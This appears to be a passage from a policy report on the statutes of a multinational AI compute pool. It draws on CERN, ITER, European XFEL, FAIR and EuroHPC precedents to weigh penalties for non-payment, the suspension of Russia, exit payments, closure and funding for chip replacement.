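Curl recommends penalties that withhold some benefit of membership, including access to compute. Cutting that access is probably the best penalty for a pool, because the other members can use the hours. The pool could cut a member's hours in proportion to the unpaid part of its bill, starting, say, 90 days after the deadline. If A paid 60 per cent of what it owed, its entitlement would fall from 35.6 to 21.4 per cent of the machine. A's universities would suffer for a decision by A's parliament, so the pool could let running projects finish and refuse only new ones. Where members mainly want a shared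 model, cutting hours would achieve little, so the pool would have to withhold new versions instead.

### When a member cannot pay

Some members want to pay but can't. SESAME is a synchrotron in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for research. Its members include Iran, Israel and Pakistan. While engineers were still testing the machine, Scientific American reported that Iran had paid its contribution late because sanctions prevented it from transferring money abroad. Cyprus had not paid its share of the running costs since its financial crisis in 2011. Pakistan had paid half its dues for the year, and only Jordan and Turkey had paid in full.

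Iran lost its UN General Assembly vote in January 2021 and blamed American sanctions for the $16.2 million it owed, according to Israel Hayom (2021). The UN Charter lets the Assembly waive the penalty when circumstances beyond a country's control keep it from paying, but Iran did not get a waiver. A year later Iran was in arrears again, and South Korea, with American agreement, paid about $18 million of Iran's dues from Iranian money frozen in Korean banks.

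A pool could write that solution into its statutes. If a bank or a foreign government blocked a member's transfer, the member would pay into an account in a country that can hold the money, and would keep its votes and hours for a fixed period, perhaps a year. If D's €70 million were stuck, the pool would still be short by about two months of running costs, so it would need a reserve of at least that size. Sanctions may also forbid the pool from supplying D with computing time, in which case the frozen money would have to count towards a refund.

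Curl cites Greece as an example of a member in financial trouble. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its CERN fees. CERN agreed to a new payment plan that temporarily suspended the fees, and Greece stayed a member.

### Russia after February 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, several shared laboratories had to decide what to do about Russia, a large partner. They reached different results mainly because they had signed different agreements with it.

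CERN had the easiest task because Russia was never a member, only an observer with a cooperation agreement. CERN suspended the observer status on 8 March 2022. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew themselves unless one side gives notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). The Council could therefore decline to renew without proving that Russia had broken any rule. That decision needed two-thirds of all member states, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The Council took the final vote on 15 December 2023, and the agreement expired on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that Russians who already held passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could work there until that day.

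Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts the cost to the others at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million for equipment that Russia had promised. About 90 of the scientists affected had found posts in Europe or the United States. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, which allowed existing work to continue but no new projects to start. The institute is formally an international organisation, but a Ukrainian physicist at CERN cites public records showing that Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of its budget. A pool that suspends a state would have to decide whether the suspension also covers bodies that the state mostly funds.

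European XFEL, the X-ray laser near Hamburg, could not rely on an agreement with Russia expiring. Russia had paid 26 per cent of the construction costs, second only to Germany's 57 per cent, and held shares in the German company that runs the laser. The company suspended its work with Russian institutions in spring 2022 but still lists Russia among the 12 countries that have signed its convention. Partners share the operating costs according to both shareholding and use, so under this formula a partner that loses access owes less and the others make up the difference. It is unclear how much Russia has paid since 2022.

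The legal obstacle is clearer at FAIR, a particle accelerator centre in Darmstadt with a similar structure. Its Russian shareholder is the state nuclear company Rosatom. Independent lawyers found no grounds in international or company law for excluding Russia. FAIR cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions and is buying replacement parts mainly in Europe, but Rosatom remains a shareholder.

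ITER, the fusion reactor in France, kept Russia as a full member. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) reports that ITER's rules do not allow members to expel one another. Russia still contributes 9.1 per cent of construction costs, compared with the EU's 45.6 per cent. Much of its contribution is specialised parts, including a large ring magnet and the devices that heat the plasma, so if Russia had left, ITER would have had to replace the hardware as well as the money.

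| Facility | Legal position | Money | Access | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Agreement expired | Other partners cover Russia's share | Ended in November 2024, except through Dubna | Cooperation over |
| European XFEL | Treaty and shares still valid | Unclear since 2022 | Suspended in 2022 | Russia still a convention state |
| FAIR | No ground for exclusion | Orders moved to new suppliers | Russian contracts cancelled | Rosatom still a shareholder |
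| ITER | No power to remove a member | Russia still contributes | Continues | Full member in September 2026 |

Olena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argues in European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) that CERN's decision shows the real limit is political will, not law. She is right that governments chose to leave ITER alone, since the EU wrote exceptions for some nuclear research into its own sanctions. But she accepts that CERN is not legally analogous to ITER, and the lawyers' advice to FAIR suggests that political will alone would not have been enough there.

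*Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* (Cramer) argues that the war has eroded the political foundations of these collaborations. A new pool can't assume that its members will stay on good terms, so it needs a suspension clause. The clause could apply when a member attacks another state, and that member should not vote on its own suspension. The clause also has to cover the suspended member's contributions. If the five-member pool suspended C and C stopped paying, everyone else's bill would rise by almost 18 per cent. The pool could use C's hours during the suspension and credit the remaining value of C's chips to a blocked account, which would avoid a claim that it had confiscated them.

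### Leaving EuroHPC

Any member can leave EuroHPC by notifying the executive director, and the departure becomes final six months later. The former member remains liable for obligations that EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice, but not for later ones. A state that expects an expensive decision therefore has a reason to give notice just before it.

The 2021 regulation replaced one from 2018. Countries that belonged to the original body, helped pay for its supercomputers and did not stay on can still vote on those machines, but on nothing else. No similar rule protects a country that leaves today. A new pool should probably give this right to every departing member, because a state that has paid for part of a machine has a fair claim to vote on its sale.

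### If the largest member leaves

Suppose the five-member pool borrows the €2.4 billion for its chips. Ignoring interest, it repays €600 million a year for four years, on top of its €400 million of running costs. Member A leaves after one year.

If A owes nothing more and the pool keeps all its chips, every other member's bill doubles. B pays €500 million a year, C €300 million, D €140 million and E €60 million. Their computing time less than doubles under ECMWF's formula. B's entitlement rises from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent of the machine and E's from 8.1 to 11.4 per cent, so E pays twice as much for about 40 per cent more time.

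The members could instead sell half of the chips and keep their bills roughly the same. They would still be worse off, because A had been paying for half of the machine and taking about a third of it. On the smaller machine, B would get 11 per cent fewer hours and E 29 per cent fewer. The building and many of the staff would also cost nearly as much for 30,000 chips as for 60,000.

Under EuroHPC's rule on earlier commitments, A would still owe its half of the remaining chip debt, €900 million, and the other members would have to cover only its half of the running costs. Their bills would be 40 per cent higher until the chips needed replacing. After that, they would have to buy half as many chips or pay double.

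### Notice, exit payments and forfeited chips

The pool could require notice that runs to the end of the chips' life. A would then pay another €1.5 billion over three years and go on using its hours, and the others would have time to find a new member. This works well if A is leaving because it has built its own machine, but badly if A's voters have just elected a government that promised to leave the pool. A departing member should also lose its vote on the next machine, because it won't be helping to pay for that machine.

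An exit payment lets A leave sooner, but the amount depends on who keeps A's share of the chips. The table is in millions of euros and uses the same 30 per cent annual fall in chip value as the earlier examples.

| A leaves after | Its half of the chip debt | Value of half the chips | A pays if the pool credits that value | A pays if it forfeits the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900 | 840 | 60 | 900 |
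| 2 years | 600 | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| 3 years | 300 | 412 | Nothing, and receives 112 | 300 |

Crediting A with the value of its chips makes leaving almost free, although it looks fair. The other members would in effect buy €840 million of chips from A in the first year, whether or not they could afford to run them. Forfeiture protects the other members much better but is harder on A. If A thinks it has a one-in-five chance of leaving after a year, forfeiture costs it about €168 million more on average than crediting, or 8 per cent of its four-year bill.

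That could put some governments off joining, though the evidence is thin. Under the ITER agreement, no member could leave for the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its full share of construction costs. All the founding members signed, including the United States, which had left the design phase in 1998 and returned in 2003. EuroHPC, which members can leave with six months' notice, has also attracted most of Europe. But ITER's members had no other way to get access to a reactor of that size, whereas a government can rent GPU-hours from a cloud company. Harsh exit terms would probably deter more countries from joining a compute pool than from joining ITER, especially if the pool offers only GPU-hours.

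A reasonable compromise would let members leave free of charge at the end of each generation of chips, with 18 months' notice. A member that left earlier would pay its share of the chip debt minus half the value of its chips. Member A would pay €480 million if it left after one year. The pool could waive the charge if an American licence condition had cut off the member's access.

All these penalties are weaker if the pool has trained a model and every member holds the weights, because A keeps its copy when it leaves. The pool can deny A later versions, but it can't make sure that A deletes the current one.

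If B, the host, left with the machines, no exit payment would be enough. The ITER agreement avoids this problem by giving the host no right to withdraw. A compute pool could also keep legal title to the chips and oblige the host to supply power until the others had moved them. Moving would still be expensive, because the chips would lose about €360 million in value if they stood idle for six months in their first year.

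### Closing the pool

EuroHPC is set to run until 31 December 2033. It would close automatically before that date if the EU or all the other members withdrew. On closure, the board would appoint liquidators to pay EuroHPC's debts from its assets. Hosts can take over the machines by paying their remaining value, or the board can sell or scrap them. Members are liable for debts only up to what they have contributed.

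Before closure, the rules for disposing of a machine depend on its type. EuroHPC and the host split the cost of scrapping a high-end supercomputer. EuroHPC's share of a mid-range machine passes to the host only after the machine has fully depreciated, so the host may get it for very little. Under the Council of the European Union's 2026 amendment, the private consortium pays to decommission a gigafactory.

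Any surplus goes to those who are members at the time of closure, in proportion to their contributions. If the five-member pool closed after three years, the chips would be worth €823 million and the debt would be €600 million, leaving €223 million before other costs. Member A would be due half of that, but if it had left a month earlier, the other four would share all of it. If the pool closed after two years, it would be about €24 million short of repaying its debt, and the lenders would lose that sum unless members had guaranteed the loan. These figures assume a buyer for 60,000 used chips. The obvious buyer is the host, which has an incentive to bid low, so the statutes should fix the valuation method in advance.

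### Changing the rules

EuroHPC's board cannot amend its statutes. It can only ask the Commission to propose a change, and the Council of the EU then decides. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) shows that Parliament has only a right to be consulted. The process is quick compared with ECMWF's, whose last set of amendments took five years. The Commission proposed the gigafactory rules in July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. The earlier amendment that created the AI factories, described by EuroHPC JU (2024), entered into force ten months after the Commission's president announced the idea.

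This process is fast, but Norway, Switzerland and Turkey have no seat in the Council and must accept its changes or leave. CERN protects its members better because every member has to accept a change to the convention, although two-thirds of them can amend the attached financial protocol. A pool could copy that division by keeping conversion rates and review criteria in an annex that members can change by vote. A member that loses a vote on something more important, such as permitted uses, should be able to leave without an exit charge.

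### Paying for the next chips

EuroHPC's rules do not oblige a state to replace a machine when it wears out. The 2021 regulation allowed one upgrade per machine, costing at most 30 per cent of the machine's original price. For the illustrative pool, that amount would buy 18,000 new chips at the original price per chip. The EU's money came from its 2021–2027 budget, while EuroHPC runs until 2033.

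If ECMWF's members can't agree a budget for the year, the centre may spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. It can commit only a quarter of that budget to new contracts, and only for kinds of spending that members have already approved. A similar rule would let a compute pool keep its machines running during a budget dispute, but not replace them.

Even a treaty may not secure members' contributions, because parliaments vote on the money every year. The United States signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. Thirteen months later, Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million the government had requested for the project.

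The safest method is to save for the next chips while using the current ones, but the founders would then pay for two generations at once. Their first four years would cost €6.4 billion instead of €4 billion, and few finance ministries would agree to that. ECMWF lets members keep money, some of it from past surpluses, in individual accounts at the centre, but each state still owns its funds and can withdraw them.

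A cheaper option is a binding subscription. About 18 months before the chips wear out, each member would have to commit its share of the next purchase, with the money already approved by its parliament. The pool would order only as many chips as the commitments covered. If A declined, the others could plan for a machine half the size or look for a new partner. The founders should set a minimum, for example enough chips for the largest training run they care about. If subscriptions fell short, the pool would close on a known date, while its chips were still worth selling.
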